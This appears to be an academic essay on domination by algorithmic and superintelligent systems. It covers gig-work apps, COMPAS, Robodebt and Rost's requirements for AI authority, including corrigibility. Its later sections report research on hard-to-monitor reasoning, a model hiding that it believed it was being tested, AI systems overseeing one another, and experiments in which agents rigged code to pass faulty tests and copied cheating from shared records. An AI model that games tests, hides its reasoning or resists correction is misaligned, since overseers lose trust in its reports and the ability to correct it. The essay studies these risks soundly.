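Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that AI used in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration can subject people to domination. People depend on these sectors for their basic liberties. Someone wrongly refused medical care, for example, may be unable to work. Maas traces the domination to gaps in the law, which leave those who build and deploy AI free to decide how it works. Her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), adds that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for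 a bad result because the systems are opaque.

The structural argument correctly explains why the courier is weak, but it doesn't show that a structure dominates her, because laws and markets cannot close her account. Muldoon and Raekstad combine the two ideas by holding that bosses dominate workers and that law, technology and economic need give bosses the power to do so. This seems the most useful answer, because the courier needs to know both whom to sue and which law to change.

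In their account of gig work, software also adds to an employer's power because an app can track thousands of workers at once, far more than human supervisors can watch, and adjust each one's pay by the minute. The company also controls what workers know. Muldoon and Raekstad draw on a 2016 study of Uber by Rosenblat and Stark, which found that drivers saw a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip but not the destination. Drivers in another study feared losing their work if their own rating fell below 4.7 out of 5. Algorithms have deleted some workers' accounts without warning or any right of appeal.

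Workers in these studies said they liked being able to choose their hours, and that freedom has value. A bonus for working on Friday night only adds an option, so it is not interference on Pettit's definition. But the company can also lower the ordinary rate whenever it likes, until only the bonus hours pay enough to live on. Couriers then choose their hours from options that the company can change while they are deciding.

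### Many small dependencies

If the app underpays the courier by a dollar on one delivery, she will not take the company to court. The philosopher Tom O'Shea noticed this problem in the lives of disabled people who depend on carers. Someone else may decide when they get up, eat, wash or go outside. O'Shea uses the term "micro-domination" for decisions that are each too minor to contest before a tribunal but together have a major effect on a person's life.

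John Danaher applies the idea to software in *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. For him, micro-domination requires that each small case be a real instance of domination and that the cases together significantly threaten freedom. His main example is Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online advertisers. She estimated that a pregnant woman's data was worth about $1.50 to them, compared with 10 cents for an average person's. She paid in cash, browsed with software that hid her identity, and removed an uncle from her Facebook contacts after he mentioned the pregnancy in a private message. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards for a stroller, a sign in the shop warned that staff had to report excessive purchases to the authorities.

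Danaher compares her to a slave who meets no interference as long as he stays within the limits his master likes. He admits she is only one case. Nobody stopped her from buying the stroller, so her story is better evidence that avoiding surveillance is burdensome than that anyone was her master.

Some of Danaher's other examples fail his own first requirement. His phone reminds him to go for a run, and a map suggests a route across town, but he can ignore both and neither company can penalise him for it. If his employer or insurer received the same data and could punish him for staying at home, the reminder could meet that requirement.

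Pay is a stronger example. A courier who loses one dollar on each of twenty deliveries a day, 250 days a year, loses

1 × 20 × 250 = 5,000 dollars a year.

She would lose more by spending an hour disputing any single dollar than she could win back. The company can therefore take a large sum from her in amounts too small to be worth disputing. If a union challenged the whole pay formula, or an inspector could examine it, 5,000 dollars per courier would be at stake.

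Danaher also considers the objection that worrying about small dependencies would make people hypersensitive. He expects that guarding against them would sacrifice some of the software's efficiency, and leaves open whether freedom is worth that loss. Protecting freedom need not always reduce efficiency, since an auditor can check a pay formula without slowing deliveries.

### When the same rule for everyone is not enough

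Some republicans hope that software will reduce domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) recounts Sparks and Jayaram's argument that a program has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and is not biased by hunger or a bad mood. If a city issued food-stall permits by computer, the head of its permit office would have very little opportunity to take bribes for them.

This is an advantage, but the empire-of-law condition requires more than treating everyone identically. If the company keeps its pay formula secret, couriers are like King Rex's subjects, who could not read his laws. If it can change the formula at will, the discretion has only moved from the supervisor to whoever edits the code, since the program will apply any version just as consistently.

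The rule may also be unlawful. A clerk who misreads a statute makes mistakes in her own files, and a colleague may notice that her results differ from everyone else's. When a program contains the same misreading, every file has the same mistake, so no result looks different from the rest.

Secrecy was the main problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

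The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

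Loomis knew his own record and what he had said in the interview, but he could not find out how COMPAS had weighed them because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. An expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The scores describe how people with similar histories behave and do not predict what one individual will do.

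The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores if they had other, independent reasons for the sentence, and it required written warnings. According to CloudNine, a legal software company, these included warnings that the method was secret and that nobody had completed a study checking the scores against the state's population. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

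The warnings may make judges more careful, but they don't give a defendant anything he can rebut. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, in which case the court did not need them. But if the judge was wrong about his own reasoning, Loomis's sentence depended partly on a number that Loomis could not examine.

The judge still made the final decision on Loomis's sentence. Northpointe has less power than a judge over any one defendant, but it can influence many more cases. Lazar points out that no one person could previously influence bail decisions in many parts of the United States without going through legislatures or courts. Northpointe's chief executive can do so by choosing which definition of fairness the program uses. How much this matters depends on how readily judges defer to a score, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

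### How Robodebt produced debts

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began an automated scheme to find people who had reported too little income. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used no secret statistics. Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and people receive less for any fortnight in which they earn money. The tax records Robodebt used gave only their pay for the whole year, so it had to guess what they had earned in each fortnight.

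The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system worked. It divided a person's pay for the year equally among twenty-six fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the system invited them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, the department demanded money back.

Here is a simplified example with invented benefit rates. Maya earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other thirteen fortnights she has no income, says so truthfully, and receives a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight. Her pay for the year is 26,000 dollars, so averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, the system calculates an overpayment of

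(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 dollars a fortnight,

or 5,850 dollars in all. Maya owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and many people on benefits had irregular work.

A person accused of owing a debt under the robodebt scheme could clear their name with old payslips. But the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so they might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), some in the department thought they could rely on tax data when they could not reach an employer. This treated a lack of evidence as evidence of debt, and an official later conceded that the assumption was flawed.

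The software made such mistakes harder to correct. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the later public inquiry's finding that the software's rules had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". An experienced clerk might have noticed that Maya's benefit began just after her job ended, but the system did not take that into account.

Australia's robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average debt was roughly 4,000 dollars, a frightening bill for someone living on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

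### Why the checks did not stop it

Pettit admires Australia's system of government partly for its independent checking bodies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that several of them had been ineffective against the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) lists the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal services, and records the royal commissioner's dismay that none had presented "any hindrance" to the scheme.

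Lawyers were the first people who could have stopped the scheme. In November 2014 Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The ministers on a Cabinet committee never saw that advice, and the following March they approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

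By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many complaints that the debts were inaccurate and perhaps illegal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the ombudsman investigated. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled that investigation too. The Royal Commission found that the ombudsman had received the 2014 advice with a false explanation that it concerned an earlier, different version of the scheme. Officials had withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

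In April 2017 the ombudsman reported that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the scheme started again. An investigator who relies on the people under investigation for documents can miss an abuse and, worse, give officials an independent endorsement to show their critics, as this investigation did.

The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their admissions to it could not be used in a criminal trial and there was too little other evidence. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal.

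The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could cancel a debt, applied the law better. It began questioning averaging in 2016, according to Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to raise debts, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The government did not appeal, so the ruling settled only one person's debt. An appeal might have produced a public ruling from a higher authority.

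*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, published by the Federal Court of Australia, notes that the tribunal heard these first appeals in private. The tribunal did not routinely publish its decisions on them either, and the Royal Commission later recommended that its successor publish the important ones. Gowder argues that courts restrain governments by telling everyone at once that an act is illegal. A tribunal that rules in private cannot do this, so the next person to receive a demand had no way of knowing that the department had already lost the same argument.

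The department also had little incentive to fix the scheme. If one person in a hundred appealed and all of them won, a department that cancelled only those debts would still collect 99 per cent of the money. Individual appeals, even if they all succeed, do little to change an automated scheme unless somebody can make the operator apply the ruling to everyone.

### What finally stopped it

In September 2019 the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and it conceded a Federal Court case that a recipient had brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that depended wholly or partly on averaging,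 according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

Unlike the tribunal proceedings, the court case and the class action were public, and together they threatened the whole scheme instead of one debt at a time. But they depended on lawyers whom welfare recipients could not have afforded. A state that wants people to be able to contest automated decisions therefore has to fund someone to bring the test case.

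Robodebt failed the empire-of-law condition. Parliament's law was about income in each fortnight, and officials replaced it with their own rule. The rule was general, and the software applied it consistently. But recipients had no warning in 2010 that they would need to keep payslips for so long, and many received demands based on income they had never earned.

The scheme formally met the dispersion-of-power condition, since two departments, a Cabinet committee, an ombudsman and a tribunal all had some part in it. But the committee and the ombudsman relied on the same officials for their facts, so a few dishonest statements made both ineffective as checks. The tribunal had its own evidence because it heard from the recipients, and it was the only one of these bodies to reach the right answer.

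Entrenching basic law would have made little difference. Australia has no national bill of rights, but the ordinary statute already forbade what the department was doing, and the department did it without needing a majority to change the law. Insulation from officeholders mattered more. The news site Crikey describes how the governments of the period undermined the tribunal's independence and sidelined a body that oversaw it. Tribunal members who depend on ministers for their next term have a reason to avoid rulings that ministers will dislike.

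Government departments held the power over Maya. The software is the least plausible candidate for what dominated her, since it could do only what officials had told it to do, and the departments could have stopped using it at any time. The structural view helps explain why they didn't. Catherine Holmes, who headed the Royal Commission, found that welfare fraud was tiny, but that politicians had long encouraged people to see recipients as the taxpayer's enemy. An agency that sent false tax bills to company directors would probably have met stronger resistance sooner.

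The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies to tell people in plain language when software makes a decision, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested setting up a body to audit automated decisions. It recommended requiring Cabinet proposals to include legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and giving officials a legal duty to help the ombudsman.

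Publishing the rules would help most with systems like COMPAS. Critics of Robodebt understood its income averaging well enough by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The changes to Cabinet proposals and ombudsman investigations address Robodebt's failures more directly than publishing the rules would. The Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had made these changes, though a duty to be candid will work only if someone eventually discovers a breach.

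### Good ends and rightful power

Robodebt's aim of recovering money that people had wrongly received was respectable, and an accurate, lawful version would have been easy to defend. But Lazar argues that a good aim isn't enough. When some people have power over others, that power detracts from the freedom of those subject to it, their standing as equals, and the community's ability to govern itself. These objections remain even when the results are good, though a large enough benefit might outweigh them.

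To answer them, he asks what the power is for, how its holders exercise it, and who they are. The holders must pursue a justified end. They must treat like cases alike, give reasons, and let people challenge decisions and remove those who persistently misuse the power. They must also have the authority to decide, which in important areas of life should come from the people affected. Robodebt failed on how power was exercised, because officials hid the legal problem and resisted correction. It also failed on authority, because Parliament had never authorised averaging as a substitute for evidence.

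Lazar illustrates the third point with the phone apps that warned people of contact with someone who had Covid-19. A central database of contacts would have helped public health workers trace infections, but it would also have reduced privacy. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, supported only a decentralised design that could not supply such a database. Lazar thinks the companies should not have been the ones to make this trade-off, even if they made it correctly.

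A republican might hesitate over the companies' decision to deny governments a record of who had met whom. Private firms can be useful checks on a state, and this record would have given governments considerable power over their citizens. But the companies answered to no voter and could just as freely have chosen the opposite. Legislators could have set the same privacy limit by law, which would have given citizens a way to change it.

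Lazar holds that procedural standards should rise with how deeply a system affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many of them it reaches. A music app that recommends songs, for instance, does not need full legal procedure. These three factors are his measures of power, and software can increase all of them at once. A lender that can disable a borrower's car remotely, for example, can skip the trouble of debt collection, so it is more likely to carry out its threat even if the penalty is no harsher.

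### Giving people a hold on the system

Most proposals for reducing this power begin with explanation. Maas objects that a dictator could explain exactly when and why he will interfere with his subjects without making them any freer. She is equally doubtful about inviting citizens to help design systems, because developers can listen to them and then ignore them. She wants the law to let citizens force developers and deployers to act on their input.

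Hamilton builds a broader programme on what Pettit calls antipower, meaning power that people can use against those who have power over them. He focuses mainly on advertising and social media. In one example, which he admits has low stakes, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window for fear that targeted advertisements on other devices will spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he is already adjusting his behaviour to a system he can't control.

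The stakes are higher when companies affect politics. Before a Turkish election in 2023, X restricted some content at the government's demand, and voters there could not hold its owner, Elon Musk, to account. When a man ran for mayor with a chatbot built on ChatGPT as the candidate, OpenAI cut off his access. That may have been sensible, but a private company had intervened in an election without answering to the voters.

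Hamilton disputes the objection that people can simply stop using such services, because leaving Google's email and document storage might mean leaving a job, and people who avoid social media still live under politicians its users elected. He would let users see why an algorithm has recommended something, override it and refuse tracking. He also wants elected representatives to regulate these systems, and citizens to be able to challenge their decisions before another system or a human authority. Since the companies operate across borders, he favours supranational institutions such as the European Union.

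His case is strongest for contestation. The individual controls are weaker, because the company designs them and can withdraw them, as a kindly master might. A supranational regulator could restrain companies that no single country can. But it would be further from the people it protected, and a citizen of a small country might find it as hard to influence as the companies.

Muldoon and Raekstad would change who owns the software. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has written its own program to take orders, match them with couriers and estimate delivery times. Because the couriers own the business, they can decide together how long a delivery should take and what the program should optimize for when it assigns work. Ownership gives them power that a company would keep if it only promised to treat couriers better.

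Worker ownership would not help people like Maya or Loomis, who had no workplace to take over, and co-operatives have to compete with companies that pay less. Even in a co-operative, a majority of couriers could vote for a pay formula that shortchanges the few who work at night. Those few would still need to see the formula and have someone outside the majority who could force a change to it.

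## Rule by a superintelligent system

Couriers who own their app can read its pay formula and vote to change it. People might be unable to inspect or change how a superintelligence, a system that thinks far better than any human about almost everything, makes its decisions. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might one day take control permanently, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

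### A friendly master

Many researchers hope to build an AI system that will keep caring about human interests however capable it becomes. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even if they succeed, the system will enslave us.

1. People are unfree if another agent can interfere in their choices at will, even if it never does.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices.
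3. Nobody could stop it, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
4. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do but not what it can do.
5. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence.
6. People should want to be free.
7. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow takes premise 1 from Pettit and considers several ways to avoid the conclusion. In one, the system asks people what they want and then does it, as a civil service carries out a legislature's decisions. But Sparrow holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that its holder must justify each use of it and people who are not convinced must be able to stop it. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they could only hope that a superintelligence would keep listening to them.

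The designers might try to guarantee that the system would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that we would still be at the mercy of a machine that could ruin us if it wanted to. He would be satisfied only if its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine that had them would count as an agent. The designers would also have to fix the machine's idea of human interests permanently, and they might get it wrong.

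Sparrow borrows premise 3 from other writers on superintelligence and says it is "an article of faith" among them. The argument depends heavily on this premise, but intelligence gives a system power only if it can act on the world or influence people who can. A system that only answers questions on an isolated computer could mislead its readers, but it would have far less power than one that ran their banks and water supply. And if a company could switch the system off or rewrite it at any time, Lazar's test implies that the company would hold the power. The public would then be dominated by people using a very capable system, which is a different problem from the one Sparrow describes.

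The last step also needs more argument, because people can want to be free but want other things more. Someone living under a cruel dictator might be better off under a different master. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that we should see this as a threat and not a promise.

### Being dominated for the right reasons

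Luck (2024) replied to Sparrow's article the next year in the same journal, *AI & Society*. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck is willing to grant that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this is reason enough not to want one. If Sparrow is right that it is, even the best outcome is bad, and nobody needs to estimate the odds of a worse one to reject superintelligence. Luck compares this to boarding a plane when the best a passenger can hope for is a hijacking that everyone survives.

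Luck first applies Sparrow's argument to God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne defines as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know what was best and nothing would tempt it to do otherwise. Humans could not overthrow this God or look God in the eye as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore want God not to exist, so anyone who would welcome a good God has to reject one of its premises. Luck also uses the comparison to answer Sparrow's doubt about built-in limits, pointing out that believers regard God as an agent even though they hold that God cannot want anything immoral.

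Luck then imagines a distant future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, plans to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. A friendly superintelligence that could not act against human interests would have to let this happen, whereas one that could would prevent it. Luck thinks the second machine is plainly better, although it dominates us. He therefore revises premise 6 to say that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this optimal freedom and draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

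The story shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing worth wanting. But its victims are the aliens, and republicans already want to restrain people who would dominate others, through laws that the restrained people help control. Luck needs a case in which no such law would work, and a war that nearly everyone wants may well be such a case.

His comparisons are less convincing. In Swinburne's account God is good by definition, but a company that trains an AI system can only test whether the system is good. Parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up, and until then a court can take a child away from a cruel parent. Gheaus herself wants parents to use the least dominating arrangement available.

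Luck says that he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. This uncertainty is the main difficulty with his position, because people would have to decide whether to trust the machine's reasons before they gave up the power to change their minds.

### Six requirements and where they already hold

Sparrow and Luck both imagine a machine that nobody can restrain. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the more modest proposal of a superintelligence with a limited job and an off switch. He argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind, which he calls cognitive comparability. A citizen can follow a minister's argument, recognise an abuse and judge a record in office. Theorists have not needed to state this assumption because it has always been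 true.

Rost judges any artificial authority by six requirements.

- Legitimacy: it has a right to decide that people can accept, and does not merely know more than they do.
- Accountability: it is open about what it does, answers to someone and can suffer consequences.
- Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest and direct what it does.
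- Subsidiarity: it decides only what smaller or more local bodies cannot.
- Resilience: if it breaks down, the rest of government can carry on.

He thinks a proposal should be rejected if it fails any one of these requirements, though he admits that no existing institution meets them all perfectly. He first applies each requirement to an institution whose experts know more than the people who check them, but not vastly more. He uses COMPAS as the example for legitimacy and central banks for accountability.

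To examine non-domination, Rost looks at the European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union law although voters don't elect its members. Committees of experts from the member states review its detailed rules. The European Parliament can take back powers it has delegated, the Council of national ministers shares in making laws, and courts can rule that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix think citizens still have too little control, because the EU lacks real political contestation over what it should do. Rost agrees that some domination remains. But the checks have some effect, and each works because someone in another institution can read a proposal and tell whether it is bad.

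Rost illustrates corrigibility with the Roman dictator. In an emergency, Rome could give one man almost complete authority for up to six months, on condition that he preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BCE, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. It was always fragile, since the rules for handing over power were stronger than the rules for getting it back. Julius Caesar later became dictator for life, and his opponents removed him by killing him. Overseers might not be able to remove a superintelligence even by force.

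### A river with a superintelligent manager

Rost then judges rule by a system far more capable than any human institution. Its constitution limits it to one area, such as monitoring a treaty, and national and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend, replace or abolish the system, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job.

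Suppose three countries share a river and have argued about it for decades. They agree to let a superintelligent system set each country's monthly share of the water. Any two of the governments can suspend the system, and the agreement lapses unless all three parliaments renew it every five years.

In year three, the system cuts one farming district's water by a third to avoid a drought it expects in year eight. The forecast rests on calculations that no hydrologist can follow. The farmers ask for a justification and get one, but they can't tell whether it is a good one, so the system fails Rost's test of legitimacy. The system may be right about the drought, but Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's warning against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone a right to rule.

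The farmers then go to court. The judges have full power to overturn the cut, but they don't know whether overturning it would rescue the farmers or ruin everyone downstream. Rost concludes that the farmers' right to contest the decision is worth very little, and that the system therefore dominates them.

The system's job would probably grow, which threatens subsidiarity. Rost describes three ways this could happen. The parliaments may be so pleased with how the system manages the river that they vote democratically to hand over the dams, and later the farm subsidies. In a flood, the system may act beyond its mandate, save a city and receive approval afterwards. Or nobody may be able to say where its mandate ends, since the flow of a river also affects electricity and food prices.

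European law has a procedure for checking this kind of growth. If national parliaments holding at least a third of the votes object to a proposal within eight weeks, the Commission has to review it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed rule on strikes and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because the Council would not have supported it. The objections are only advisory, so an authority with a better record than its critics could easily ignore them.

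Finally, all three countries would depend on one machine. If it failed, the water supply could fail everywhere at the same time.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Problem under a superintelligent authority | What Rost thinks it would take to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS | People can't assess its reasons | New theory |
| Non-domination | European Commission | People can't effectively contest its decisions | New theory |
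| Subsidiarity | Parliaments' objections to EU proposals | Success brings it more and more decisions | Better design |
| Resilience | Financial regulation since 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better design |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its performance | Possibly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictator | It may be able to resist correction | Possibly technical progress |

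Rost calls the first four failures structural because they would arise in any version of the proposal and get worse as the gap in ability grew. He thinks better institutions might repair two of them. Firm limits on the mandate, enforceable by an independent body, would help with subsidiarity, and several systems that checked one another would help with resilience.

Rost doubts that any redesign could restore non-domination. When an official has too much power, republicans divide the office, narrow its mandate or replace the person who holds it. None of these remedies would make the farmers or their judges better at assessing the system's decisions. Pettit's idea of control also assumes that people can recognise when they have grounds for complaint. Rost therefore thinks that republicans need a new account of what it could mean to control an agent that far outperforms them.

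It is not obvious that they do. Pettit's theory already implies that the river system dominates the farmers and that the countries should not give it this power. A theory can show that an arrangement is wrong without explaining how to make it acceptable. Rost is right, though, that republicans have no remedy to offer people who already live under such a system, or who would face some disaster without it.

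He classifies corrigibility by why a superintelligence might accept being shut down. It might value human oversight, it might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust serves good government, or its design might make resistance impossible. From a republican point of view, people in the first two cases would still depend on its good will, like the slaves of a kindly master. Only the third would satisfy Sparrow, and nobody has shown how to achieve it in a system this capable.

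Even a working off switch could become useless, because after twenty years the three countries might have no engineers left who could run the river, and suspending the system would mean losing the water. They could guard against this by running the river themselves for one month every year. This would waste some water, but people would keep the skills to manage without the system.

### Why the checks would fail together

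Rost's main finding concerns how the requirements depend on one another. A legislature today may struggle to follow a central bank's reasoning, but it can still see whether prices are rising and can still question or replace the governor. One weak check need not weaken the others. Rost argues that under a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all fail at once, because each of them requires overseers who can judge the system for themselves. (The other three requirements fail for separate reasons.)

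Farmers seeking a justification, legislators holding a hearing and judges hearing an appeal would all need to know whether the river forecast was sound. In the Robodebt case, the Cabinet committee and the ombudsman both failed because they relied on the same officials, and an honest second source would have helped them. The river's overseers could have several honest sources and still be unable to judge the forecast, so adding more sources would not help.

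They might try to judge the system by its results. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy, and takes it from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. We can rely on a good doctor this way without understanding medicine. But it works much better for some tasks than for others. Suppose the system's job is to prevent a catastrophic drought that would otherwise have a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year. If the system did nothing useful at all, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would still be

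0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77 per cent. A clean record at the first renewal would therefore tell the parliaments almost nothing. If the system also published a forecast of the reservoir's level every month, they could compare sixty forecasts with a measuring pole.

Rost suggests limiting a superintelligent system's authority to tasks whose results people can judge. He warns that the system might learn to influence the measurements, and that it may be the only one able to tell whether they capture what people care about. A familiar solution to the first problem is to have someone else take the measurements. The second is harder because measuring the water level in a reservoir, for example, does not show whether the farmers' sacrifice was fair.

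### Opaque or incomprehensible

How bad this would be depends partly on why people couldn't follow the system's reasoning. Rost calls reasoning opaque when people lack access to it or lack the tools to read it. COMPAS was opaque because its maker kept the method secret. He calls reasoning incomprehensible when people could inspect every step and still not follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is neither, since a patient reader can follow it. Rost regards opacity as an engineering problem and incomprehensibility as a permanent one. He says that if the problem turned out to be only opacity, legitimacy would no longer be among the failures that need new theory.

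The evidence from current research on opacity is mixed. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's AI models, used to aim at a full understanding of how they work. In the year before Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it turned towards research that could improve safety within about six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

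One reason Lindsey gives is that an easier source of evidence is becoming less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

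Researchers can partly make up for this by reading a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn that activity, a long list of numbers, into ordinary English. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe the numbers in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but does not directly reward them for being true. Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and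 deploy methods for inspecting a model's internal activity.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the more hopeful working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in even the largest models. In one well-known older image-recognition network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary design improvements, which engineers had made for other reasons, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret.

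If this holds up, opacity may well be solvable. But someone can understand every instruction in a program without seeing why the whole program works, so a system could remain incomprehensible even to people who understand its neurons.

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. A mathematician may be able to check in a week a proof that she could not have found in a lifetime. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because he thinks its advantage would come from mental operations that humans cannot perform, and that it would lose this advantage if it had to reason as we do. But it could use those operations to find an answer and then justify the answer with reasoning that humans can check. The river system might compare a billion possible schedules and then give an argument for the best one that any hydrologist could follow. Overseers could refuse to act on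 a decision until they had such an argument, and accept that they would sometimes turn down good advice. This approach would work less well for forecasts, and worst where the system had to weigh one group's losses against another's.

### Can AI systems check one another?

If people can't judge a superintelligence, perhaps other AI systems can. Rost suggests several systems with different objectives that monitor one another. This would apply the dispersion-of-power condition to machines, and how well it worked would depend on whether they failed independently.

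In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents, with 20,111 agents in all. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid told the agents to report any task they could not complete and not to rig their programs to pass. An agent counted as cheating if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

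Agents that worked alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that labelled each teammate's programs as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. Further experiments traced this higher rate to a sentence telling agents that programs that passed the tests would be accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

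Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, and each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

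The experiment closest to Rost's proposal had one agent review the others' work. The reviewer approved only 1 cheat in 172, although it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. But both the cheats and the reviewer's decisions went into the shared record. Of the 172 agents that read the record, 59 then cheated, even though nearly every cheat they saw was marked as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

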